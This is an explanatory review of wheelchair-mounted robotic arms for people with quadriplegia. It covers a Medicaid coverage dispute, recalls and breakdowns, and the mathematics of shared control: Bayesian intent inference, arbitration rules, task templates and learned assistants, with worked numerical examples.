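Craig (2026), in *Court ruling provides robotic arm as device for Webster man with quadriplegia*, reports that Devin Hamilton had a Kinova robotic arm, lost it and spent years getting it back. Hamilton, a 38-year-old mechanical engineer in New York State, has cerebral palsy and quadriplegia. He kept Kinova's demonstration arm for several months during the pandemic because the company could not take it to public events. Using a joystick, he ate without an aide, cooked with a microwave, shaved, brushed his teeth and twisted open pill bottles.

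Without the arm, he had fallen several times while trying to pick things up off the floor. He sometimes skipped meals because cooking and eating alone were too tiring. When he ate out without an aide, he had to lower his face to the plate because he could not manage cutlery. "I'd have to eat like an animal," he told Craig. He says he values being independent, at home and in public, and feeling more comfortable when his aides are away.

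The state has approved 98 hours of help a week for Hamilton, but because of a shortage of aides he sometimes gets only 50 to 60. Massachusetts refused another applicant a feeding robot partly because an attendant already fed her. Hamilton's alternative to the arm, for some 40 hours a week, was to have no help, and he was already taking risks in those hours. An assessment of a robot arm's dangers should also count the falls and missed meals that can happen when nobody is there to help.

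New York's Office for People with Developmental Disabilities refused to pay for the arm, which can cost more than $50,000, and a hearing officer upheld the refusal in March 2025. Both considered the Jaco experimental. In November 2026 the Appellate Division, Fourth Department, a regional appeals court, ruled that the state had erred and that Medicaid should cover the arm. The judges also rejected the state's request for another hearing, after an appeal that had lasted more than four years. Hamilton is using a Jaco again.

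Other states have been inconsistent too. In *Reversal of Policy by Department of Social Services* (2021), Disability Rights Connecticut welcomed that state's decision to cover the arm after repeated denials, but the Connecticut Department of Social Services (2023) later held a hearing on another refusal. In Ohio, according to Legal Aid of Western Ohio, a Medicaid plan told a girl named Adison that a robot arm had no medical purpose and was for "comfort and convenience". A state hearing upheld the plan's decision.

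The insurer Anthem makes the best case for refusing to cover the arm. It points out that the evidence consists of the 31-person trial, the seven-person case series and some case reports, that users needed extensive help with setup, and that nobody has shown how long the arm lasts or whether it improves health. Much of this is fair. But a large controlled trial would be hard to run with so few potential users, and the uncertainty is mostly about average effects. A trial in a person's own home can settle within days whether she can use the arm to drink, eat and pick up a phone. German insurers already base their decisions on such trials, though they still turned down 15 of the 85 patients in the ALS study.

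### Injuries, breakdowns and abandoned arms

There are few public records of harm. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Total Product Life Cycle* database lists 12 reports between 2022 and 2026 in the Jaco's product category, seven of them from 2022. The category covers powered artificial hands in general, so some or all of the reports may concern other devices. The low count is mildly reassuring, but there are few of these arms, and users don't have to report a bruise or a near miss.

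The one well-documented hazard is electrical. In July 2024 Kinova began warning users that a Jaco with a damaged outer coating could start a fire if it touched a wheelchair that was leaking current. The FDA attributed the problem to the device's design. HealthExec's *FDA issues Class I update on robotic arms* reports that the regulator gave the recall its most serious rating, though nobody had reported an injury. The recall covered every lot, a total of 949 arms worldwide according to RegDataLab (2024). Users did not have to return the devices. Kinova offered to inspect them remotely and supplied protection such as pads.

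In its notice to French users, Kinova (2024) listed damage as slight as scratches, chips and nicks, which an arm that opens doors and picks things off the floor will surely get over the years. Kinova told users to unplug the arm at once if a damaged part could touch the chair. Many of these users cannot pull out a plug, so they would have to find somebody to do it and then manage without the arm.

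Ordinary breakdowns are documented even less. In Quebec, a finger on one user's robotic arm broke and was repaired free of charge. Another user complained that the motors were weak and that the arm would not last more than five years. One family had a seven-year-old arm and dreaded raising the money to replace it. Another parent had raised $3,500 in two years towards an arm priced at $35,000 to $40,000.

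Nobody seems to have counted how many people stop using their wheelchair-mounted arms. The long-term studies recruited current users, and arms that are no longer used generate no incident reports. The Swiss trial planned by Fosbrooke and colleagues will help with part of this problem by lending an arm to people with tetraplegia who have not already chosen and obtained one. But they will use it for only six days, which is too short to show who would give it up after a year.

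### What makes the effort worthwhile

Much of the value comes from small tasks that nobody planned. A user drops something, wants another sip or needs the phone, and a carer's visit cannot be timed for any of these. One user in Quebec attached a two-foot cable tie to the fridge handle with electrical tape so that the arm could pull the door open. Hamilton made his own combined cutlery for the gripper. An arm that offered only a menu of prepared tasks might serve drinks faster, but direct control lets users do things that no engineer foresaw, such as opening a fridge with a cable tie.

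Users also trust an arm that behaves the same way every time. In a given mode, the same push on the joystick produces the same kind of movement, which may be partly why all 14 German users felt safe, though the survey didn't test that explanation. The clearest evidence comes from a household in Quebec where a motor failed. The user's parent used to go out without worrying, but after the failure the parent phoned someone nearby before leaving to ask whether the user could call them if the arm stopped working.

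Slowness matters less than an engineer might expect, at least when the alternative is waiting for someone. In two older studies, people at work took longer to do a task with a robot arm than with a caregiver's help, but other research found that workers asked for less help once they had an arm. However, participants in *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users* said they might try the arm first when alone, but turn to a caregiver when time was short. The daily Jaco users who told Herlant and colleagues that they often gave up on eating were objecting to the number of movements rather than to slowness. The two problems differ because a user can rest while a slow arm finishes a movement, but not while she is steering it.

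That burden is heaviest for people with the most limited means of controlling the arm. The accounts from Quebec and New York that mention a control method describe a joystick. The German clinics prescribed the arm only to patients who could operate it, and some lost that ability while they waited. People who can use only a switch or a few puffs of breath have the most to gain from a robot arm, but they hardly appear in the evidence that manual control works well.

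## How a robot infers the user's goal from few and noisy commands

Software can help steer a robot arm, but only if it has a good idea of which object the user wants. She could name the object each time, but Jain and Argall (2019) argue in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics* that announcing every goal could add to her mental load. They try to infer the goal from the commands she gives anyway. Most research on recognising people's intentions relies on watching their bodies move, and *Intention Reasoning for User Action Sequences* points out that this generally presupposes intact physical abilities. If the user has tetraplegia, the software may have little input except from a joystick or a straw.

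### The noisy-rational model

The usual starting point is an assumption about the user: she is more likely to give a command that makes progress towards her goal than one that doesn't, but she sometimes gets it wrong. Researchers call this the noisy-rational or Boltzmann-rational model. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities when new evidence comes in, turns it into an estimate of her goal:

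P(goal | command) ∝ P(goal) × exp(β × progress)

The left side is the probability that she wants a particular object, given the command that has just arrived. P(goal), the prior, is the probability before the command. Progress measures how well the command moves the gripper towards that object, for instance by how much it shortens the distance. β stands for the reliability of the input. At zero, commands tell the software nothing, and as β rises, the software treats each command more and more as exactly what she meant. The sign ∝ means that the results still need scaling so that they add up to 1. (Strictly, one should also divide each exponential by its total over all the commands she could have given. The simple version assumes that this total is about the same for every object.)

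A woman wants the cup from a table that also holds a phone and a pair of glasses. The software starts with equal priors and a β of 2. Her first push, forward and to the left, scores 1.0 for progress towards the cup, 0.6 for the phone and −0.2 for the glasses, since it takes the gripper slightly away from them. Multiplying each score by β and taking the exponential gives 7.39, 3.32 and 0.67, which sum to 11.38. The software therefore estimates the probability that she wants the cup as 7.39 / 11.38, or 0.65.

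| Object | Progress | One push, β = 2 | Two pushes, β = 2 | One push, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Phone | 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Glasses | −0.2 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.23 |

A second identical push raises the probability that she wants the cup to 0.83. If she has a strong tremor and β is only 0.5, one push makes the cup only slightly more likely than the phone. She would need eight identical pushes to reach 0.83, because the probability depends on β times the number of pushes.

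Equal priors are rarely the best choice for somebody's own kitchen table. If she usually has a drink at this hour, the software might start the cup at 0.6 and the other two at 0.2 each, and her first push (at β = 2) then raises the cup to 0.85. But the same prior can mislead the software when she wants to make a call. If she pushes straight at the phone, and the push scores 1.0 for the phone and 0.6 for the cup, the software still rates the cup as more likely, at 0.55 to 0.41.

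### Setting β for each user

β only means something relative to the scale on which a system measures progress. Jain and Argall fitted a value of 0.045 to their pilot data, while Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, arrived at 10. That doesn't make the second group's users 200 times more reliable. It does mean that a designer can't copy β from somebody else's paper.

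Copying β from other users is also risky. Suppose the woman's commands have a β of 0.5, but the software assumes 2 because its designers tuned it on people with steady hands. Her tremor sends the first push straight at the phone. The software gives the phone a probability of 0.65 and may start to steer there, whereas the correct β would have given it 0.42. Setting β too low is safer, but then the robot helps late and she does most of the steering herself.

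In *Mathematical Models for Human-Robot Systems in Assistive Robotics*, Jain (2019) fitted β to each person. The participants were 24 people without motor impairments and six with them, of whom four had spinal cord injuries, one had muscular dystrophy and one had cerebral palsy. Half of each group used a joystick and half used a sip-and-puff device. Each participant first drove the robot arm to known objects, and an optimiser then searched for the β that gave the lowest log-loss on those movements. Log-loss at each moment is −ln(p), where p is the probability the software gave to the true goal. It is 0.43 when p is 0.65 but 2.8 when p is 0.06, so confident mistakes raise it sharply. Jain reports that a person's own β worked better than values fitted to other participants. A value fitted in one session may still become inaccurate, for instance when the user tires.

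Some errors do not fit any value of β well. If a user's spasticity always pulls the joystick to the right, her pushes are wrong in a predictable way, and setting β low discards the information in them. Software that modeled the pull could correct for it. Nejati Javaremi and colleagues took a step towards such correction by recording individual error patterns for sips and puffs. Even small departures from the model can matter. Masters and Sardina show in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* that leading methods give counterintuitive results when the observed person is only slightly irrational.

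A simpler error is to count the same push many times. At 30 readings a second, a shaky push that lasts half a second produces 15 readings. If the software treats each reading as a separate command, then even with β at 0.5, one stray push toward the phone raises the estimated probability that the user wants the phone to 0.95. Jain and Argall average the commands over two seconds, which smooths out a tremor but doesn't by itself prevent the double counting.

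### Users who change their mind

The basic formula assumes that the goal stays the same. Suppose the woman pushes ten times towards the cup and then decides she wants her glasses so she can read. Each push towards the glasses scores 1.0 for them and −0.2 for each of the other two objects. She has to push ten times towards the glasses before their total score equals the cup's, because the software still counts all the earlier pushes.

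Jain and Argall's recursive Bayesian filter, which updates its estimate with every new reading, deals with this by adding one step:

new P(goal) ∝ P(command | goal) × Σ P(goal | previous goal) × old P(previous goal)

Before each command, the sum moves a little probability from every goal to the others, to allow for a change of mind. Jain and Argall set the chance of a change at 0.1 per update. In the example, this keeps the cup's probability from rising above about 0.95 however often she pushes towards it, and two pushes towards the glasses are enough to raise theirs to 0.87. It also slows the cup's rise slightly, so her second push towards it takes its probability to 0.81 instead of 0.83.

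One filter infers the user's goal from both the user's commands and the gripper's distance from each object. In a test, 12 able-bodied novices drove a Kinova arm with a joystick and in some trials switched targets halfway. A method that used only the distance to each object did not clearly favour one goal until almost the end. Another, which used the whole path so far, identified the goal earliest, but after a switch it often assigned high probability to the wrong goal. When people switched targets, the filter had significantly better log-loss than this second method. People also finished faster when the filter guided the robot's help than when a version that used distance alone guided it.

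Jain and Argall also asked people to watch recorded movements of the arm and name its target. They were right less often than the filter, but when unsure they tended to say so rather than guess wrongly. An assistive robot should also hold back when it is unsure, since help towards the wrong object can be worse than no help. The software calculates its confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely goals, and offers help only if the gap exceeds 0.3. After the woman's first push, the gap is 0.36 at β = 2, which is just enough for the software to help, and 0.08 at β = 0.5, which is too small.

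### Evidence from gaze and past movements

The filter can incorporate other evidence, most obviously gaze, by the same multiplication. In *Gaze-Based Intention Estimation for Shared Autonomy in Pick-and-Place Tasks*, Fuchs and Belardinelli (2021) call eye movements the earliest and most reliable behavioural cue to what a person will do next. They recorded people's gaze during simulated remote-control tasks and trained statistical models on it. The models predicted the next action well, even for new users and new arrangements of objects.

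Suppose the woman looks at the object she wants 70% of the time and at each of the others 15% of the time. If she looks at the cup during her first push, the probability that she wants it rises from 0.65 to 0.90. With the strong tremor it rises from 0.42 to 0.77, so a single look helps more than several pushes. A stray glance does less harm if the robot treats it as evidence rather than as a command. If the phone lights up and she looks at it, the phone becomes the most likely goal at 0.66, but one more push toward the cup at β = 2 makes the two equally likely again. A badly calibrated tracker is a bigger problem, because more looks make its error worse.

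Designers can also learn the predictor from recorded movements. Farhadi and colleagues fitted β and the weights for errors of direction and speed to 1,968 cursor movements with known targets. On 194 new movements, their predictor picked the right target 74.6% of the time after a quarter of the path, 91.2% after half and 98.7% after three quarters. Help would save the most steering early in the movement, when the predictor was least accurate. The movements were two-dimensional, and the researchers screened the participants in their user study for neurological diseases that affect movement. A predictor fitted to people without such diseases may do much worse with someone who has a tremor.

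### Goals that nobody listed

All these methods divide the probability among a list of candidates. If the woman wants a napkin and the list contains only the cup, the phone and the glasses, their probabilities still add up to 100%. According to *SARI* (2022), assistive arms typically treat her commands as mistakes and steer her back towards a known goal. Because people repeat their tasks for months or years, *SARI* instead learns new goals and skills, such as opening a door, from the user's own repeated control of the arm, though it can't help her the first time she does a new task.

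Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, use a camera on the robot's wrist to draw up the list on the spot. Their system is called VOSA, for vision-only shared autonomy. An object detector counts the objects in view, a clustering algorithm divides the camera's depth measurements into that many groups, and the centre of each group becomes a possible goal. VOSA then scores each one:

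score = 0.3 × agreement with the command + 0.7 × exp(−distance)

This method is cruder than a Bayesian filter. It doesn't use earlier commands, and being close to an object can outweigh what the user is asking for.

Eighteen people from a university campus compared VOSA with plain joystick control and with a system given a list of goals in advance. When the list was complete, VOSA came within 10.5% of the other system's time and 16.3% of its joystick input, and was significantly faster than plain control. In a second task, the target sat behind two other objects, and only those two were on the list. The system with the list kept pulling the arm towards one or the other, and did significantly worse than plain control. One participant complained, "The robot is stuck in an infinite loop!" On a seven-point scale, people rated that system's helpfulness at 1.8 and VOSA's at 5.2, and nobody preferred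 the system with the list. In a third task, in which someone kept putting new bottles on the table, VOSA was slightly faster than the system with the list, but not significantly.

The result with the incomplete list is strong evidence that a wrong list is worse than none, but weaker evidence that VOSA would work in a kitchen. The researchers specified where objects could go once the user had picked them up, and VOSA relies on the detector to count the objects correctly. Its goals are also only points in space, so it can infer that the user is heading for the oven but not that she wants to open it.

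Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, get a language model to propose actions as well as objects. Several copies of the model read a description of the scene and suggest goals such as "open the oven", and the software groups suggestions that mean the same thing. It stops when

1 − (goals suggested only once / suggestions so far) ≥ 0.95

For example, 20 suggestions would be enough if exactly one goal appeared only once among them. Goals suggested more often get a higher prior, and the joystick commands then update the probabilities. The model keeps proposing new goals as the scene changes, so "put food in the oven" can be added once the oven door is open.

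If the user's command points away from the motion that every listed goal would require, the software classifies her goal as probably missing from the list. It then returns full control to her and passes this information to the model for the next round of suggestions. This safeguard is sensible, but it would fail if she wanted an unlisted napkin just behind a listed cup, because a push towards the napkin also fits the cup. VOSA's participants had trouble with this kind of layout when the target was missing from the list.

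Twelve people from a campus tried the system, and 11 preferred it to the alternatives, including plain joystick control. They succeeded about as often as with plain control and took about as long, but spent less of that time steering. One alternative also used an AI model to guess the goal, but it took over completely once it had a guess, and participants said it "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal". The researchers put printed markers on the objects to keep object recognition from affecting the comparison, so the study doesn't show how often the system would miss objects on a cluttered table.

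Longer lists can also cause errors when they contain similar options. *LESS is More* (2020) criticises how the noisy-rational model handles such options. If a person can go left or right around an obstacle, adding several nearly identical routes on the right makes the model predict that she will hardly ever go left. Something similar can happen with goals. If the detector lists the phone and its case as two objects with equal priors, the cup's probability after the woman's first push is 0.50 instead of 0.65, although nothing on the table has changed. Grouping suggestions that mean the same thing, as Fu and colleagues do, avoids the most obvious cases.

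### Objects that stand close together

Sometimes the list is complete and β is right, but the commands fit two objects almost equally well. If the phone stood nearly in line with the cup, the first push might score 0.95 for the phone. The cup would then have a probability of 0.50 and the phone 0.45, and the woman would need about 16 identical pushes to raise the cup's probability to 0.83. The gripper might have arrived by then. The robot could ask her which object she wants, and a later section discusses when it should.

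If she knows the software is interpreting her commands, she can also make them clearer. Suppose the original scores apply again and the cup is the further left of the two objects. She can push further left than she needs to, which might score only 0.9 for the cup, but 0.3 for the phone and −0.4 for the glasses. The cup's probability is then 0.73 instead of 0.65. With a sip-and-puff device she can't exaggerate a direction, because each breath moves the arm along one dimension, but she can move sideways first.

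In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) worked out what a robot gains by expecting the human to choose actions partly for what they will teach it. They call her choices pedagogic, and they call the robot's interpretation pragmatic because it takes her teaching into account. In the exponent of the formula that predicts her actions, they replace progress toward the goal with the best result she and the robot together can expect after her action, which depends on what the robot will infer from it. In a simulated kitchen, the human wants soup but the robot expects to make salad. She waits instead of adding spinach. A robot that takes her actions literally fails to work out that she wants soup. The pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it helps make soup.

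With four possible recipes and β = 5, the pragmatic pair cooked the right dish 97% of the time, compared with 46% for a robot that took a simulated expert's actions literally. With noisier input (β = 1), the figures were 29% and 24%. So signalling helps least when the input is unreliable, which is when it would be most useful. The person and the robot must also share the convention. A robot designed for exaggerated signals could misread someone who pushes straight toward what she wants, perhaps because a bigger movement hurts.

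The robot can exaggerate as well, so that the user sees which object it has inferred. Otherwise, a shortest path towards the cup looks much like one towards the phone, and she has to keep steering in case the robot is wrong. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, measure how clearly a movement a reveals the inferred goal:

L = log P(a | inferred goal) − log P(a | most likely rival)

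The probabilities come from the noisy-rational model, as if the user were making the movement herself. In the cup example (again leaving out the totals), moving straight to the cup gives L = 2 × (1.0 − 0.6) = 0.8, while the path that bends to the left gives 2 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 1.2. At each step, the software picks the movement with the best combination of λ × L and closeness to the goal. With λ at zero, the robot moves in the ordinary, efficient way.

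Liu and colleagues first tested this on a screen, where 20 people steered a dot towards one of two targets that lay close together. Halfway through, the software paused and participants reported whether they felt the robot had understood them and which target they thought it had inferred. With ordinary assistance, they felt understood in 38% of trials and named the inferred target correctly in 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Both figures rose to 96% with λ at 5 and to 99% with λ at 10. The stronger setting didn't improve people's ratings of how well they worked with the robot, and some found it too assertive.

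Fifteen people then used a game controller to steer a real arm towards one of two boxes 8 cm apart. Legible motion cut their control effort by 27% and raised their rating of how intuitive the robot was from 5.1 to 8.3 out of 10. Reaching the box took 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9, but that is a good tradeoff for someone whose hand tires quickly. A screen can show the inferred target without the arm taking a detour, as Farhadi and colleagues' interface did by highlighting it, but the user then has to look away from the arm.

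Liu and colleagues did not test cases where the robot is confident about the wrong target. A clear movement towards the phone might let the woman notice the error sooner, but it might also be harder for her to overrule. They also used only two targets. With a third object to the left of the cup, a path that bends away from the phone would look like a path to that object.

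## How control is divided between user and robot

Once the software has estimated which object the user wants, it needs a rule for combining its own commands with hers. Roboticists call this arbitration. When the estimate is right, most rules get her the object, and they differ mainly in how much steering they save her. The rule also determines whether she can still get the object when the estimate is wrong, and how much effort that takes.

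### Linear blending

The best-known rule is a weighted average. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, showed that earlier kinds of assistance fit one general scheme:

motion = (1 − α) × U + α × P

One way to share control is for the robot to carry out a blend of two commands, (1 − α)U + αP, where U is the user's command, P is the command the software would give by itself, and α is the software's share, between 0 and 1. "A Policy-Blending Formalism for Shared Control" (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) proposes that α should rise with the software's confidence in its prediction of the user's goal.

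Suppose the woman pushes straight ahead, which is (1, 0) if the first number means forward and the second means left. The software predicts that she wants the cup, which lies in the direction (0.6, 0.8), and its confidence gives an α of 0.65:

motion = 0.35 × (1, 0) + 0.65 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.74, 0.52)

The arm moves forward and to the left, 35 degrees away from her push and 18 degrees short of the line to the cup. It also moves about 10% slower than it would under either command alone, because the two commands partly cancel.

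Suppose the software is wrong and pushes straight forward, (1, 0), while she pulls straight back, (−1, 0). At α = 0.65, the arm still moves forward at 30% of full speed. At 0.5 it stands still, and it moves backward only when α is below 0.5. A designer who wants her to be able to reverse the arm in every situation has to cap α below 0.5, which also limits the help she gets when the software is right.

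*Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks* compared a "timid" version of the software, which had a cap on how much control it could take, with an "aggressive" one that took over once its confidence passed a threshold. Eight students moved their own arms to steer a robot toward the farther of two objects. In half of the tasks, the software headed for the nearer object instead. Wrong help added about 30 seconds to a task on average, and it hurt performance most in the aggressive version. Participants preferred the aggressive version for hard reaches when the software was right and the timid one when it was wrong. Some said they stopped trusting the aggressive version after seeing the robot make a mistake.

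People can overcome misdirected assistance if their input has enough weight against the robot's. In *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, Aronson and Short (2024) set up a Kinova arm in a public walkway and invited passers-by to pick up one of two cups of sweets. The assistance pulled the arm towards three empty spots around the cups. When user and robot had equal weight, the 30 participants grasped a cup in 35% of their first four attempts. The 16 who had done worst then got 80% of the weight and an arm that moved at half speed, and they succeeded 95% of the time. The five who had done best got 20% of the weight and a faster arm, and still succeeded 50% of the time.

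Because the weight and the speed changed together, the study can't show how much each contributed. Most participants were students, and the session took about ten minutes. Someone whose hand tires quickly could not keep pushing against such a pull for an entire meal.

Designers can also let users set the weight given to their own control and the robot's. Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, had 17 people, four with spinal cord injuries, tune the assistance on a robot arm. All 17 settled on a setting.

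### How blending can cause a collision

Averaging can also fail even when the software has the goal right. Suppose a glass of water stands between the gripper and the cup. The woman steers past it on the right, (0.8, −0.6), while the software plans to pass it on the left, (0.8, 0.6). Both paths are safe, but with α at 0.5 the blend is (0.8, 0), which drives the arm straight into the glass. If she notices in time, she can let go of the joystick, and the arm then follows the software's path.

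Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, shows that linear blending follows from a probabilistic model only if the user and the software each have a single best path, with worse paths on either side of it. This assumption fails around an obstacle, where there are two good paths with a bad one between them. Trautman proves that, in general, linear blending does not give the best combination of safety, efficiency and agreement with the user.

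When the user and the robot would steer the arm around different sides of a glass, the simplest solution is to choose one side, preferably the user's. Another is to treat the division of control as an optimisation problem, for example by altering the user's command only when it would lead to an unavoidable collision. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) calls this indirect blending. A separate filter that blocks unsafe motion would also protect the glass, but it could leave the arm stuck in front of it.

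### Helping before the goal is certain

Hindsight optimisation, which Javdani and colleagues introduced in 2015, lets the robot help from the start of a movement instead of waiting until it is confident. The software considers each movement it could make next, estimates what that movement would cost for every possible goal, and weights those costs by the goals' probabilities. It then makes the movement with the lowest expected cost:

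a* = the action a that minimises Σ b(g) × Q(x, a, g)

Here b(g) is the belief, or probability, that the user wants goal g, and x is the arm's current position. Q is the total cost of taking action a now and then continuing optimally to g.

Take the woman with a strong tremor, whose first push leaves the cup at 0.42, the phone at 0.35 and the glasses at 0.23, too close for Jain and Argall's filter to offer help. Hindsight optimisation compares its options, here with invented costs in seconds:

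| Movement over the next two seconds | If she wants the cup | If she wants the phone | If she wants the glasses | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight towards the cup | 6 | 8 | 10 | 7.6 |
| Between the cup and the phone | 6.5 | 6.5 | 10 | 7.3 |
| Stay still | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8.0 |

The arm moves toward the gap between the cup and the phone, which is useful whichever of the two she wants. The method is named after a shortcut in calculating Q, which is to assume that the true goal will be known right after the next step, as if looking back. This keeps the calculation manageable. But because it assumes the goal will become known anyway, it assigns no value to asking her what she wants or moving just to find out.

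In Javdani and colleagues' tests, people reached their goals faster and with less input using the researchers' method than using one that predicts a goal before acting. Participants' ratings were mixed because some valued speed and others valued staying in control.

When the robot is wrong about the user's goal, her main difficulty is that she may have no guaranteed share of control over the motion. In the extreme case, her commands only change the probabilities the robot assigns to each goal, so she can redirect the arm only by supplying evidence for another goal. Aronson and Short tested an adapted version of this method in a computer game. Twenty-four people moved a ball to pop bubbles, and they popped the most when the software had all the control. Ten of them reported pressing keys more or less at random, and one wrote, "I realized that I was not in control." This did little harm in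 the game, where every bubble was worth the same, but it could matter more to a user who wants one particular object.

In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) designed a robot that, like Fu and colleagues' system, returns control to the user when her commands fit none of the goals it knows. The robot then learns the new task by watching her do it.

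### Task templates

Another approach leaves the steering to the user but limits what her steering can do. The review *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest form, in which she positions the hand while the robot controls its orientation or grip. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has developed a much fuller version for EDAN, a power wheelchair with a robot arm and hand. The whole machine has 17 degrees of freedom, but the user controls it with three continuous signals and a click, which software can read from weak muscle activity.

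Each EDAN template divides a task into stages. For pouring, the stages are approaching the cup, tilting the bottle and pouring. During the approach, the three signals move the hand in three directions, as in direct control. During pouring, two of them rotate the bottle around its tip and the third raises or lowers it, while the software limits the tilt. Distances, contact forces or sensor readings trigger each change of stage, so the user doesn't have to switch modes. To open a drawer, she only has to push towards it, and the software turns the hand and lines it up with the handle. She then pulls back, and if the arm runs out of reach, the wheelchair rolls backwards to continue the movement.

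*An assistive robot that enables people with amyotrophia to perform sequences of everyday activities* (Hagengruber, Quere et al., 2025) describes tests of EDAN with three people with muscle wasting. Two were 52-year-old women with spinal muscular atrophy who could hardly move their limbs. The third was a 24-year-old man with muscular dystrophy who could still use a joystick, and who used muscle signals for vertical movement and clicking.

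After four or five sessions, one of the women and the man each used the robot to take a mug from a drawer, pour water into it from a bottle, drink through a straw and put the mug back on the table. She took 9 minutes 20 seconds in her own home, and he took 7 minutes 48 seconds in a laboratory kitchen. The other woman did only the pouring and drinking, in 3 minutes 39 seconds, while lying beside the robot. She couldn't attempt the whole sequence because no qualified carer was available to move her into the wheelchair.

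Both people still spent about 30% of the total time using the tablet or with no task active. Drinking took the woman 44 seconds and the man 6, because she could not move her head and had to place the straw exactly in front of her mouth. They did three of the steps by direct control, and taking the mug out of the drawer was the man's slowest step at 88 seconds. The study showed that these users could complete the sequence, but not how much effort the templates save, because it did not compare the templates with direct control on the same tasks.

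EDAN gives the user several ways to override the software when it is wrong. The robot moves only when she gives input, so she can stop it by relaxing. She can also back out of a movement by reversing her command, or return to direct control through the tablet. These options matter because the software can start a template automatically, based partly on how close the hand is to an object.

The user can do less to correct a template that is right about the task but wrong about the details. A small error in an object's estimated position can spoil a movement, and one of the women spilled water for this reason. Hagengruber and colleagues say that EDAN still needs a mode for correcting the assistance partway through a task. The templates also don't account for nearby obstacles, and engineers have to write each one by hand.

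### Handing over a whole task

The user can also choose a task and let the software do all of it, which suits people with very limited input channels. Zhang, Dossa and colleagues (2026), in *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation*, combined gaze tracking with a cap that reads brain signals. The user looks at an object to select it and imagines a movement to trigger an action. Labels such as "Place" and "Use" show the available actions. Eighteen healthy participants used the system to drink, use a drawer and operate an oven, and rated its usability "good". The researchers have yet to test it with disabled users.

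If the robot misreads the choice, the user has to stop the arm, then either choose again or steer from where it stopped. This requires a stop signal that works while the arm is moving. A person who needs several seconds for each selection may not be able to stop a reach that takes only a few seconds.

In *NI-ACT*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a system that reads a brief burst of brain activity once, turns it into a fixed intent and leaves the entire grasp to a learned controller. They tested it with a simulated arm and brain recordings from monkeys. Each scene contained three cubes, and only the brain signal indicated which one to pick up. Across 132 new scenes, the arm lifted the correct cube 81% of the time when the controller received a rich description of the brain activity, and 69% when it received only one of seven directions.

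The system reads the user's intent only once per attempt, so noise in the signal can't make the arm wobble, but a misreading lasts for the whole attempt. If the arm sets off towards the phone, it continues there even if the user's brain activity then clearly indicates the cup. A version for people would need a separate way to interrupt the arm.

### Learned assistants

Engineers can let software learn the arbitration rule instead of writing it themselves. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and gradually favours those that earn a higher score. Farhadi and colleagues used this method in their 2026 system, BRACE, to set α based on the probabilities of all the goals and on the surroundings. They trained BRACE with a simulated user. They also show mathematically, under certain assumptions, that the best α falls as the goal becomes less certain and rises as the space gets tighter.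 The software might therefore help little while the arm crosses an open table and more when the gripper has to line up with a small pill bottle. In their tests, BRACE raised success rates by 36.3% over unassisted control and by 6.3% over earlier learned assistants.

*Adaptive Human-Robot Policy Blending for Shared Control Teleoperation* (Oh, 2024) also used reinforcement learning. The resulting rule gives the user more control at decision points, such as where the paths to the cup and the phone divide. This is sensible because a small push there can determine which object she gets.

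Other assistants use diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic examples of the kind of data they were trained on. The assistant adds some noise to the user's command and then removes it, which shifts the command towards movements that succeeded in the training data. Adding more noise gives her more help but preserves less of her original command. One version that Farhadi and colleagues used for comparison steps in only when it scores its own action higher than hers. If she wants to do something unusual, such as pushing the phone aside with a closed gripper, a diffusion model may treat the movement as an error. The best protection against this is a control that lets her turn the assistance down or off.

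AI copilots can greatly improve control through brain-computer interfaces when the brain signals are weak. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a system that combines signals from the scalp with software that infers what the user is trying to do. The software draws on previous movements and context as well as brain activity, according to an expert commentary from Science Media Centre Spain. Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis* reports that the copilot improved the performance of a participant with paralysis almost fourfold. With the copilot, the participant could also use a robot arm to move coloured blocks to set places, which had been impossible without it.

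This last result is the strongest argument for copilots, but it also shows their main risk. A person who can't complete a task without the software probably can't steer against it either. The copilot must therefore either respond quickly to weak signs of disagreement or have a separate, reliable way to stop it.

### Blending with a pretrained robot model

Vision-language-action models take in camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. Because they train on many different tasks, engineers might not have to write a template for each one. The models also fail, often in ways a person can correct. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lets the user make these corrections. Its software combines the user's command with the movement the model has already chosen, so nobody has to retrain the model.

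They tested three rules. With takeover, α drops to 0 as soon as she touches the controls. With equal blending, it drops to 0.5. The third rule depends on the angle θ between the two commands:

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos θ))

The model gets nearly all the control when its command and the user's point in the same direction. Each gets half when the commands are at right angles, and the user gets nearly all of it when they are opposed.

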